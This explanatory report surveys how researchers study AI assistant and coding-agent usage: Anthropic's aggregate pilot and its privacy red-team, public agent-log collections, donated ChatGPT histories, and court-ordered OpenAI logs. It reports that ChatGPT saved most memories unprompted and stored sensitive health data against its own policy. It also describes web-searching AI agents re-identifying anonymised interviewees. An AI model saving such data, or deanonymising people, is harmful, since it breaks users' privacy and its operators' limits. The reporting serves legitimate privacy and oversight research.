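Suppose Claude gives a certain kind of harmful advice in 2% of conversations, and the labelling catches 90% of those cases but wrongly flags 5% of the others. The reported rate is then 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. If an update doubled the true rate to 4%, the reported rate would rise only to 8.4%. It would rise by the same amount if the true rate stayed at 2% but the new version wrote in a style that raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6.7%. A researcher could not tell these two cases apart without a sample of conversations that someone has read.

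Some messages that appear to come from users are written by other AI agents. In its earlier study, METR checked for this kind of misattribution by reading 100 messages from its most advanced user, and found no obvious mistakes. It could not do this check in the pilot.

### The privacy tests

Anthropic wanted the results to be anonymous and judged them by three criteria from draft guidelines of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the European Union's privacy regulators.

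- Isolation: no combination of attributes in the data is unique to one person.
- Linkage: nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere.
- Inference: the data do not support a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual.

Anthropic takes its model of an attacker, the "motivated intruder", from the United Kingdom's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. The intruder is a competent person who wants to identify someone and will use any publicly available resource. Anthropic assumes this person also has the most capable AI models and knows how the study worked. The attacker succeeds by linking an identifiable person to a conversation, learning a sensitive fact about them or about a small recognisable group, or uncovering an organisation's private plans. Narrowing the candidates to a few people may be enough. Anthropic considers it much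 worse to identify twenty people who may have sought advice on ending a relationship than twenty who may like swimming.

Researchers at Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab tried to break the privacy protections on the clusters Anthropic intended to publish. Anthropic gave them two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. They could not identify any user or succeed at any other attack in the threat model. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description had kept distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases.

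The threat model also acknowledges that subtraction can reveal a count that the software has suppressed. If frustration in a cluster of 100 conversations is published as "low" in 70% and "medium" in 29%, the remaining conversation must be "high". Anthropic treats this as a harm only if it leads to one of the disclosures above. That is reasonable for a single figure about an unknown person. But Stanford's results include tables that cross each question with the others, and someone who already knows a little about a user could combine several counts recovered this way.

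The Imperial test is good evidence that an outsider with modest resources could not identify anyone from these clusters in 2026. Its threat model excludes the security of the raw conversations on Anthropic's servers. The published results will remain available as AI models improve, so a later attacker will have better tools than the Imperial researchers did.

### The pilot as a model for learning agents

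Anthropic chose METR's sampling window so that it included the release of a new Claude model, which lets METR compare use before and after. Stanford's data also include the model version that produced each conversation. Researchers studying a learning agent could ask the same questions about a fresh sample every week and sort the answers by checkpoint.

Such comparisons still mix changes in the model with changes in its users, and frequent updates leave fewer conversations for each version of the model. Stanford's 249,834 conversations covered 15 days. If Claude had received new weights every five hours, as Cursor's Composer can, those days would have included 72 checkpoints with about 3,500 conversations each. For a behaviour that occurs in half of conversations, samples of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.4 percentage points between two checkpoints. Many small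 clusters would fall below the minimum size and be dropped from the results. Pooling a week's checkpoints would make the samples larger, but researchers could no longer tell which update caused a change.

The pilot was also slow, running from February to August, and Anthropic found it resource-intensive. On that timetable, a study of an agent like Composer would describe a version long out of service.

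Changes in an agent's memory are harder to study this way because they require longitudinal data. Insights treats each conversation separately, and a random sample will seldom contain both a user's correction and its effect on a later conversation. Part of Anthropic's privacy case is that combining studies would not help an attacker much, because each uses its own random sample and time window. Anthropic says it would revisit this argument if it supported longitudinal research.

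Anthropic could link a user's sessions on its own servers, have Claude judge whether a correction changed what happened later, and release only the totals. Researchers would then learn how often corrections lasted without following any individual themselves. But a person's conversation history is more distinctive than a single conversation. Repeated reports on the same people also increase the privacy risk, because if one person left the group and little else changed, the difference between two monthly reports could reveal that person's answers. Users would also need a new explanation, because Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* currently promises "never analyzing any specific individual or customer's behavior".

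### Who controlled the research

The three groups chose their questions, analysed the results and drew their own conclusions. Anthropic selected the groups, helped them phrase their questions, paid for the runs and operated the software. Its Societal Impacts team, which ran the pilot, had the final say on what to release. The Stanford group also had a grant from Stanford's AI institute.

Choosing trusted partners makes sense for a first attempt, but it leaves out critics whom the company does not know. Anthropic now invites other researchers to register their interest. Groups that hope for a second study also have some reason to avoid quarreling with the company. Nothing published so far would seriously embarrass it, so the groups' contractual freedom to publish has not been tested hard.

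Anthropic's strongest safeguard was to publish the exact results the groups received. *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, a post by the privacy software seller Captain Compliance, reports that the release has 2,077 rows. Other researchers can use the release to check the groups' calculations and dispute their interpretations, but not to ask new questions or check labels against the text of the conversations.

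The right to protect confidential information could matter much more in a study of how a model changes, as METR found in a separate project. It examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgment more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

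Anthropic redacted less than 5% in the usage pilot because counts of what people discuss with Claude reveal little about how Anthropic builds its models. A learning agent's reward definition and update history would reveal much more about that, and the pilot's agreements would have let Anthropic withhold them as confidential.

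## Chats and agent logs collected without the companies

The three groups in Anthropic's pilot chose their own questions but could not read any of the conversations. Other researchers have collected conversations they can read, without the cooperation of the company behind the model. Some offered people a free chatbot in return for their chats. Others copied the records that coding agents leave in public code repositories. Still others asked users to export and share their own histories, a method known as data donation.

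### Free access in return for chats

WildChat, the public collection on which Anthropic's partners tried out their questions, contains conversations with OpenAI's models. Zhao, Ren and colleagues collected them through a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. Users had to opt in to the collection of their chats and request headers, the technical details that a browser sends with each message (*WildChat*, 2024). Each conversation is labelled with the user's country, state and hashed IP address (a code computed from the internet address) instead of a name. The code hides the address, but the text of a chat may still reveal who the user is.

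The first WildChat release contained 1 million conversations, and a later one contains 4.7 million. Most come from people who tried the chatbot once. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 95% of users in the larger release had a single conversation, and only 837 of 2.6 million had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. These counts are uncertain because a "user" is a hashed IP address. People in an office may share one address, and one phone may use several in a day. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which examines how people's conversations change over time, treats its user-level results from WildChat with caution. It also found huge spikes in daily conversations late in the collection period, apparently from something other than ordinary conversation.

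A free, anonymous chatbot like the one behind WildChat also attracts particular uses. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring chat collections, found a distinct cluster of WildChat users writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. It also found more creative writing in WildChat than in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots. Zhao and colleagues report that WildChat has the widest variety of potentially toxic requests among the collections they compared. This makes it useful for studying misuse but a poor guide to how common misuse is.

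WildChat's users knew that researchers would collect their chats, so they may have avoided some subjects. They also reached the models through the researchers' chatbot rather than OpenAI's own product. WildChat therefore shows how people talk to a model, but it reveals almost nothing about an assistant that remembers them.

### Pull requests and full traces

Programmers who share their code usually keep it in public repositories on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. To propose a change, a person or an agent opens a pull request, which shows the changed lines and reviewers' comments. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents from 116,211 repositories. It identifies agents by their account names, labels and details stored with the code, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). Developers can turn these marks off, as *Agentic Much?*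 (2026) points out, so an unknown number of agents' contributions look like human work.

Researchers need an agent's trace to see the files it read, the commands it ran and the attempts it abandoned, because a pull request contains only the result. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of traces from nearly 18,000 conversations in 707 repositories, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. The developers had installed Entire, an open-source program that records conversations with coding agents and stores them beside the code, and had made the records public. Baumann and colleagues found the records through GitHub's search, then used software to remove names, contact details and access keys.

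Because Entire links each conversation to the code that the developer finally saved, outsiders can measure something close to what Cursor used to evaluate Composer. Baumann and colleagues use two measures:

coding efficiency = agent's lines that survive / all lines the agent wrote

code survival rate = agent's lines that survive / agent's lines left when it finished

In SWE-chat, users kept 59.4% of all the lines the agents wrote (efficiency) and 65.4% of the lines the agents had not replaced themselves (survival rate). Users interrupted or objected to the agent in about half of all turns, whereas Claude Code, the most common agent, stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code. These sessions introduced 0.47 possible security faults per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code themselves. The agents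 did not necessarily cause this difference, because people may give them different kinds of work.

SWE-chat probably makes agents look better than they are, because a session leaves no record in the repository if the developer abandons everything the agent did. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate each recorded session's success from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. They calculate that if 20% of all sessions had failed completely and left no record, the true average would be 58.6.

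### AgentLogs

GitHub runs coding agents on its own servers and, for public repositories, displays each task and its log on a web page. For *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected these logs in three stages. Developers did not have to install anything, and failed sessions were not lost.

1. They took a list of nearly 2 million public repositories with at least 10 stars, which users give to projects they like.
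2. They asked GitHub's programming interface for every agent task in each repository, then used an undocumented part of the Copilot interface to get details such as what had started each session.
3. They downloaded the session logs and linked them to pull requests, the runs on GitHub's servers and user accounts.

The version with data up to 29 September 2026 contains 363,624 tasks, 635,886 sessions and 75.6 million log entries from 40,565 repositories. A session is one run of the agent, and a developer who asks for a correction starts another session on the same task. The logs contain prompts, the agent's reasoning text, tool calls and their results, and token counts. They also cover sessions that ended in an error and sessions whose code the developers rejected.

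The first findings are mostly descriptive. Only 2.18% of the repositories had used GitHub's agents. Developers started 29.5% of sessions by mentioning the agent in a comment on a pull request and 18.0% by assigning it an issue (a written report of a fault or request for a feature). Sessions with a log averaged 45.6 tool calls, mainly for handling files and running commands. Use rose to about 3,000 sessions a day in early April 2026, then fell to about 840 by September. The number of recorded sessions also jumped in late 2025. Between 24 November and 8 December, 35,080 of 54,299 sessions were requests for code review, a type that is rare at other times. Richards and colleagues suspect that GitHub briefly recorded these requests as agent sessions, so the jump may be due more to a change in record-keeping than to a change in how developers used the agents. This is a risk of relying on records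 that a company creates for its own purposes.

The developers in AgentLogs had chosen to work in public but had not agreed to take part in research. Richards and colleagues reduced each user record to an account name, a number and a creation date, but they do not describe any comparable cleaning of the log text. Baumann and colleagues cleaned their log text even though the developers in their dataset had opted in to public logging.

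A different agent dominates each of these collections. OpenAI's Codex opened 65% of the pull requests in the most detailed part of AIDev, Claude Code accounts for 69% of SWE-chat's sessions, and GitHub's Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the runs in AgentLogs. These shares depend on what each method could detect, so they can't be used to estimate market share. A difference between two collections could come from the agents, the developers or the method of collection.

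### What Microsoft could see

Microsoft's researchers have used the company's own data to study GitHub Copilot. The data covers 13.5 million conversations with 95.1 million turns, about 37 times as many conversations as AgentLogs has tasks. According to Richards and colleagues, the Microsoft researchers published only aggregates and released no prompts, tool inputs or agent output.

Microsoft's aggregates still help in judging the public collections. They show an average of about 7 turns per conversation. The average is 1.7 in AgentLogs, counting each task as a conversation and each session as a turn, and nearly 13 in SWE-chat. People who send an agent off to work on a server apparently give it far fewer follow-up instructions than those who work beside it, so a finding about how users correct an agent might not hold for both ways of working. If Microsoft published more breakdowns, by type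 of task or version of the agent, outsiders could reweight their public samples to match its full population of users, with little loss of privacy.

### How a user donates a history

Data donation relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Article 15 gives people a right of access to the personal data a company processes about them, including a copy. Article 20 adds a right to data portability, which covers data a person has provided to a company, if the company processes those data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. The company must supply the data in a machine-readable format and, if the person asks, send them directly to another organisation where technically feasible.

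The right to portability is narrower than the right of access. European regulators' guidance counts a user's activity records as data the user provided, but excludes conclusions the company drew from them. A note in which ChatGPT infers that a user fears failure is personal data, so the right of access should cover it, but the right to portability probably does not. Neither right gives a user the model's weights, the reward definition or other users' feedback. A score computed from one user's reply might count as personal data, but the company could object that disclosing it would reveal a trade secret.

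A design that Boeschoten and colleagues proposed in 2022 keeps most of the exported data away from the researchers.

1. The user requests an export from the company and downloads it.
2. Software on the user's own device opens the file, extracts only what the study needs and discards the rest.
3. The user looks through the extract and decides whether to donate it.
4. If the user agrees, the software sends the extract to the researchers.

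Personal details are easier to remove from data in neat columns, such as a list of videos watched, than from chats, where they can appear anywhere in the text. Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 35% of the donated conversations they studied. A program on a phone can delete email addresses reliably, but it may not recognise a description of a neighbour's divorce. Thorough cleaning also removes details, such as names and illnesses, that researchers need if they are studying what an assistant learned about its user.

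### Three years of ChatGPT use

Karnam and colleagues used a simpler procedure. They recruited 300 people in the United States and four European countries through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each participant needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity with ChatGPT. Participants requested their data from OpenAI and uploaded it to the researchers' website. They received $5 for their conversations and up to $7 more for a survey and optional files. The researchers collected the conversation text but not the file with names and contact details. Nearly half of the participants lived in the United States and generally had no right to a copy of their data under European law, so their donations presumably depended on OpenAI offering the same export to everyone.

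The donated data contain 138,231 conversations and 825,672 turns from December 2022 to January 2026. Karnam and colleagues compared the donors with 300 of WildChat's most active users. The donors had about as many conversations each, but their conversations were more than twice as long, and their histories covered an average of 714 days rather than 333. The donors wrote their messages before anyone asked them to take part, so the study could not have influenced what they wrote.

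GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the conversations. In a sample of 50 that people also labelled, its labels were correct about 77% of the time on average.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of topics per participant | About 1.0 in May 2024 | 1.7 by mid-2025 |
| Participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month | About 40% around May 2024 | Nearly 70% by mid-2025 |
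| Average share of a participant's turns in which ChatGPT was a companion | 5.7% by May 2024 | 9.1% by mid-2025 |
| ChatGPT's messages in which it presented itself like a person | 30% around mid-2024 | About 60% at the end |
| Conversations in which the user followed a suggestion from ChatGPT | 11% before GPT-4o | Almost 50% afterwards |

Karnam and colleagues measured the variety of topics as an entropy. The Stanford group used a similar measure to test its questions, but scaled it to run from 0 to 1. If Karnam and colleagues used natural logarithms, a rise from 1.0 to 1.7 is like going from about 2.7 equally common topics (e¹·⁰) to about 5.5 (e¹·⁷).

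Some of the measures would rise even if the only change were that people used ChatGPT more often. Suppose that 6% of a person's turns are companionable and each turn is independent. The chance of at least one companionable turn in a month is 1 − 0.94¹⁰ = 46% for someone with 10 turns and 1 − 0.94²⁰ = 71% for someone with 20. Doubling use would account for nearly the whole rise in the table's second row. The third row does not have this problem and also rose, so people probably did change how they treated ChatGPT to some extent.

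The cause of the changes is harder to establish. GPT-4o arrived in May 2024 with better voice features, but people also grew used to ChatGPT, and new participants entered the monthly averages as they started using it. The donated histories make it possible to remove the effect of newcomers by comparing only participants who were active both before and after the release. Participants addressed ChatGPT in human terms in a steady 20 to 30% of turns, while ChatGPT's own human-like messages doubled, which suggests that the change in tone came mainly from the model. However, the labels were broad. Saying "you" to ChatGPT counted as treating it like a person, and ChatGPT saying "I" counted as behaving like one.

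### Memories in the donated files

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied how ChatGPT built up its memory of 80 of these donors. When ChatGPT saves a memory, it calls an internal tool named "bio", and the export contains the tool's confirmation. The researchers searched for these confirmations, then traced each one back to the note ChatGPT had written and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 donors.

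Only 4% of the entries followed a message with words such as "remember" or "note that", so ChatGPT apparently saved the other 96% without being asked. About half of the entries described something about the user's mind, most often a wish or a goal. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless asked, but 7% of the entries contained the kinds of data that European law protects most strictly, especially health data.

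GPT-4o also checked whether each entry followed from what the user had written. Given the full history, it rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. Some apparent errors came from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to, so the true error rate may be lower.

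These records partly show what a learning agent learned and from which message, but not what effect the learning had. The study matches each memory with the message that led to it, not with the later answers it influenced. To measure the effect, researchers would have to ask ChatGPT the same question with and without the memory. Dash and colleagues studied memories that ChatGPT saved during a conversation, with a confirmation beside the user's message. OpenAI's newer dreaming process may leave no such confirmation.

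Dash and colleagues then trained open models to imitate how ChatGPT writes memories. The best model, trained on the data of five users, produced notes with an average similarity of 0.70 to the real ones, where 1 means identical in meaning. It learned to predict the content of a memory but not when ChatGPT would save one. In the conversations where ChatGPT saved something, only about 9% of messages led to a memory, and outsiders still do not know how ChatGPT selected those messages.

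### Making donation easier

In 2023, researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics asked AI companies to build in a way for users to donate their chats, through a simple download or a direct connection to a research project. Their proposal, published in Tech Policy Press as *Beyond Red Teaming*, would be more convenient than the alternative at the time, a browser extension that copied each chat from the screen. Extensions are expensive to build, can't easily capture chats on phones, and may expose researchers to legal threats.

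Their main scientific argument is that people willing to donate may differ from other users in ways researchers cannot measure, so statistical corrections cannot fully remove the self-selection bias. Every extra step also drives some people away, so a donation button would improve the sample as well as save effort. A survey could reveal at least the donors' age, views and habits. This is sensible, but a button would not persuade people with something to hide, so studies of fraud or severe distress would still miss many of the people they are about. Self-selection biases comparisons of the same person over time less, because each donor serves as their own baseline.

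Donated chats can contain information about people other than the donor. In Karnam and colleagues' data, facts about family and friends were among the most common personal details, and those relatives and friends had not consented. The New York group was therefore too optimistic about privacy when it argued that chatbot conversations have no social component and so avoid a problem of social media, where a user's feed contains other people's posts. Karnam and colleagues protected the people mentioned by keeping the donations on secure servers, sharing them with nobody and promising to delete them within three years of the project's completion, but this prevents other researchers from checking the labels. With WildChat and AgentLogs, anyone can check a published finding against the text, but also read about the people in it.

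Companies have less power over donation than over other forms of access, because the right of access does not depend on their terms of service. The terms matter more when researchers analyse the data. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of five AI companies as of November 2025. OpenAI prohibited classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits and inferring sensitive attributes about them. Anthropic prohibited systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Both donation studies used GPT-4o to find health information. Karnam and colleagues looked for it in people's messages, and Dash and colleagues in the memories that ChatGPT had saved. It is unclear whether OpenAI's rule covers such work, and a cautious university lawyer might advise against it.

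Davidson and colleagues propose a standard addition to companies' terms that would explicitly allow genuine research with ethical oversight. Researchers can also avoid those terms by running open models on their own machines, as Dash and colleagues did for part of their study. AgentLogs cites GitHub's policy of allowing people to gather public data, but it relies on an undocumented interface that GitHub could close at any time.

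### Obsolete models

Research on chats often appears after the models in them have gone out of use. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analysed 100,000 WildChat conversations, mostly with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The conversations were about two to three years old when the paper came out, so its findings may not describe what people experience with newer assistants.

Baumann and colleagues address this by continually adding to SWE-chat, but the additions make its releases harder to compare. Between the April and September 2026 releases, the agents' coding efficiency rose from 44.3% to 59.4%, while the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707 and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The agents may have improved, or the newer participants may have used different agents for easier work. Unless researchers compared the same developers, agents and kinds of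 task, this apparent gain of about a third would hide a real effect as small as the one Cursor reported for Composer.

The age of the data matters less for research on learning itself. A history that spans two versions of an assistant is still evidence of how the change affected users and the assistant's memory, even after both versions are no longer available.

### Evidence of learning in each collection

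| | WildChat | AgentLogs | Donated ChatGPT histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person over time | Unreliable, by internet address only | Possible, by account name | Yes, often for years |
| Steps of a task | Messages only | Tool calls and their results | Messages and some internal tool calls |
| Model version | Product name | Product name, missing for 25% of sessions | Product name |
| Agent memory | None | Occasional calls to memory tools | Notes that ChatGPT saved, with the messages before them |
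| Weight updates and propensities | None | None | None |

Public repositories may be the best place to study changes to an agent's instructions. Many developers keep these instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, which several coding agents read, and the repository stores every version with its date. AgentLogs does not include the file's history, but researchers could retrieve it from the same repositories and compare the agent's sessions before and after each edit. Because developers edit the instructions in many repositories at different times, researchers could more easily separate the effects of the edits from those of a change in the model or in GitHub's service.

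*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), which collected traces for 7,581 pull requests, found that developers often assign the same issue to Copilot several times and have it open a new pull request each time. These repeated attempts partly make up for the missing propensities because they show some of the other actions the agent might have taken. They are not a fair sample, though, since developers may be more likely to ask again when the first attempt disappoints them.

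Researchers can't tell from any of the collections whose feedback changed a model's weights, but they could look for unexplained drift in its behaviour. About 165,000 sessions in AgentLogs used Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the weights behind that name stayed fixed, any gradual change in the model's behaviour must have come from the instructions, the tools, the tasks or the developers. Researchers could use the size of that change as a baseline for an agent such as Composer, whose weights can change several times a day. If Composer drifted much more on similar tasks, its updates would be a likely cause, but only Cursor could say which updates were responsible.

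## Court-ordered ChatGPT logs, published interviews and the limits of anonymisation

Researchers who collect chats without a company's help depend on people who volunteer or who work in public. A court can order a company to hand over the conversations of people who did neither. In a New York copyright case, two judges have required OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with names removed, to the publishers and authors suing it. Academics gained no access, but the dispute created a public record of how OpenAI stores chats, what it removes to protect users and what private information remains.

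The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers and groups of authors brought similar cases. They argue that OpenAI copied their work to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces it for users. The chat logs are relevant to the second claim, and the court issued separate orders requiring OpenAI to keep conversations and to hand them over.

| | Order to preserve | Order to produce |
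|---|---|---|
| Date | 13 May 2025 | 7 November 2025 |
| Conversations covered | Those that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted | A sample of 20 million that OpenAI had retained |
| New readers outside OpenAI | None | The plaintiffs and their experts |
| Outcome | The general duty ended on 26 September 2025 | A second judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026 |

### Keeping chats that users had deleted

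In January 2025, the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to make OpenAI keep all its output logs. She refused, but asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May she still had no clear answer, and the publishers had told her that the number of deleted chats was significant. Her *Order* of 13 May (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to keep and store separately all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

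OpenAI objected that it already held tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. Wang answered in her *Order* of 16 May that someone who had found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein accepted this reasoning on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

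The same problem affects any study of retained chats. Suppose 10% of chats were deleted and these contained copied articles ten times as often as the rest. The true rate of copying would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times the rate in the retained chats, and no amount of retained data would reveal the error.

Wang told OpenAI at a hearing that the preserved data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). The parties later agreed to end the order, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion from 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area,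 Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to nearly 90 website domains that the publishers had named, many of them news sites.

For four and a half months, OpenAI kept chats that users had deleted. After its duty to preserve chats ended, it continued to store the preserved chats of users elsewhere in the world, although nobody had yet shown that any particular chat was relevant to the case.

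### Handing over 20 million conversations

OpenAI (2025) described how the sample was made in a brief of 10 December. The company compresses old conversations, and only limited details such as the date stay searchable. It said that searching for a phrase would require decompressing and processing every conversation. The publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million and eventually agreed to 20 million. The publishers chose nearly all of the 20 million from a list of metadata, and OpenAI spent months retrieving the text and removing names, contact details and numeric identifiers.

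The parties then disagreed about who should receive the result. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that matched. It would use keywords and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of n consecutive words that also appear in the publishers' articles. For the other conversations, it would supply only the output of classifiers, programs that sort conversations into categories. The publishers estimated that 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations (0.001% to 0.006%) had a specific connection to their work.

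OpenAI also argued that the text could still do harm after de-identification, because the process leaves in medical details, finances, immigration problems and confidential source code as long as they do not directly identify anyone. The people who wrote this text are not parties to the case and had no chance to object. OpenAI cited *S.E.C. v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 ruling in which an appeals court faulted a trial court for ordering the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations without first limiting it to the relevant ones. OpenAI added that Wang had refused to make the Times hand over logs of its own use of OpenAI's models, which contained the same kind of private material.

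Wang's *Order* of 7 November nevertheless required OpenAI to produce the whole de-identified sample. She noted that a California court had ordered Anthropic to produce an entire sample of 5 million records in a music copyright case. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered those records voluntarily. Wang refused to reconsider in December, explaining that conversations without copied text were also relevant because OpenAI's defence relies partly on what else people do with ChatGPT. She cited three protections for users: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifiers, and a protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with confidential evidence.

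On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld her decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. The National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that the ruling covered the authors' cases as well as the publishers'.

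OpenAI's proposal, which resembled the aggregate access in Anthropic's pilot, would have protected users better, but the other side would have had to trust OpenAI's search, which is hard to check when the events are rare. If experts read 3,000 of the unmatched conversations and found no copied text, they could be 95% confident that the search had missed fewer than about 3 in 3,000 of them, or 0.1%. But 0.1% of 20 million is 20,000 conversations, far more than the 1,200 at issue. To show that the search had missed fewer than 200, the experts would have to read about 300,000. The case for handing over everything is much weaker for a question such as what share of conversations concern the news, because reading a few thousand would be enough to answer it.

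### What the redactions did to the evidence

The publishers then complained that OpenAI had removed too much. On 15 January 2026, Wang called the extent of the redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them quickly and remove less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*).

Journalism is full of names, places and numbers, and software that hunts for personal details can easily mistake a copied article for a private disclosure. If it wrongly removes each word with probability q, a run of n words survives intact with probability

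(1 − q)ⁿ

If redaction mistakenly removes 2% of words (q = 2%), only 36% of 50-word runs survive intact. An analyst searching for exact runs of that length would miss almost two-thirds of the copying, even though 98% of the words remain. Mistaken redactions tend to cluster, so the real loss would differ, but nearly complete text can still be a poor basis for counting copied passages.

The software can also miss personal data, which exposes people. Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 35% of the conversations in donated ChatGPT histories. If the same share held for the court's sample and the software failed on 1% of those conversations, 70,000 would still contain identifying details. A stricter filter would reduce this number but damage more of the evidence.

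In March 2026 Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Comparing these with later logs could help show what the filter changed.

### The case in November 2026

OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a campaign site's account of the brief OpenAI filed on 23 October. If the chats were a random sample, that rate of 1.2 per million would have a plausible range of about 0.8 to 1.8 per million. It would also imply about 12,000 such outputs in every 10 billion conversations, so publishers' text could be reproduced often even if individual users rarely saw it happen.

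The publishers dispute that the sample can support any such estimate. In a motion for sanctions on 9 July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of the logs they had requested, and redacted the rest until they were "unusable". They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They also alleged that OpenAI already had de-identified, searchable logs when it told the court that it would have to build a custom system to search them.

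An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations false and accused the Times of trying to invade the privacy of uninvolved people (*OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). In August, the company told the court that it had neither broken the preservation order nor misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). On 2 November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which decides issues without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

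Academic researchers would find it even harder than these publishers did to test a company's claim that a particular search is impossible. The publishers had court powers, sworn testimony from an OpenAI employee and, by July, two years of hearings. The Times had spent more than $28 million on its cases against AI companies.

In the same case, OpenAI also proposed a more limited form of access for its training data. This was a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could inspect the data on laptops the company supplied. The News Plaintiffs complain of restrictive conditions and repeated trips across the country. A university might still prefer a better-run version to receiving copies of chats, because the text never leaves the building and preventing copying does not damage the text as redaction does.

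The 20 million logs would be of limited use for studying how an agent learns. The publishers selected separate conversations, and removing numeric identifiers may have cut the links between one person's chats. The parties argued about copied text and privacy, so they did not need reward signals, memory states or update histories.

### Anthropic's published interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic introduced an AI system that conducts interviews, and released transcripts of its conversations with 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, about how they use AI in their work. Unlike the ChatGPT users, the participants had consented to the public release of their transcripts, which did not give their names.

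A month later Tianshi Li of Northeastern University published *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026). She examined 24 of the scientists' interviews using widely available language models that could search the web. The models linked six interviews to specific scientific works, which revealed the works' authors and, in some cases, pointed to a single person as the interviewee.

Scientists can be identified from anonymised interviews because they talk about projects that are described publicly elsewhere. A combination of topic, method and circumstances can be unique even if each part is common. A person with a search engine could already make some of these links, but it took patience and knowledge of the field. An AI agent can do the work at a small cost per transcript, so an attacker no longer needs a reason to target a particular interviewee.

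The 25% rate (six of 24) is not the risk for the whole dataset. If none of the other 101 scientists could be identified, the rate among scientists would be about 5%. Most of the 1,250 participants were not scientists, and many presumably have no public list of works to match. A paper often has several authors, so finding the paper may leave several candidates, and outsiders cannot confirm a match without Anthropic's list of participants. Li's result also does not measure how often ordinary chats could be traced to their writers, since few people spend a chat explaining their published work.

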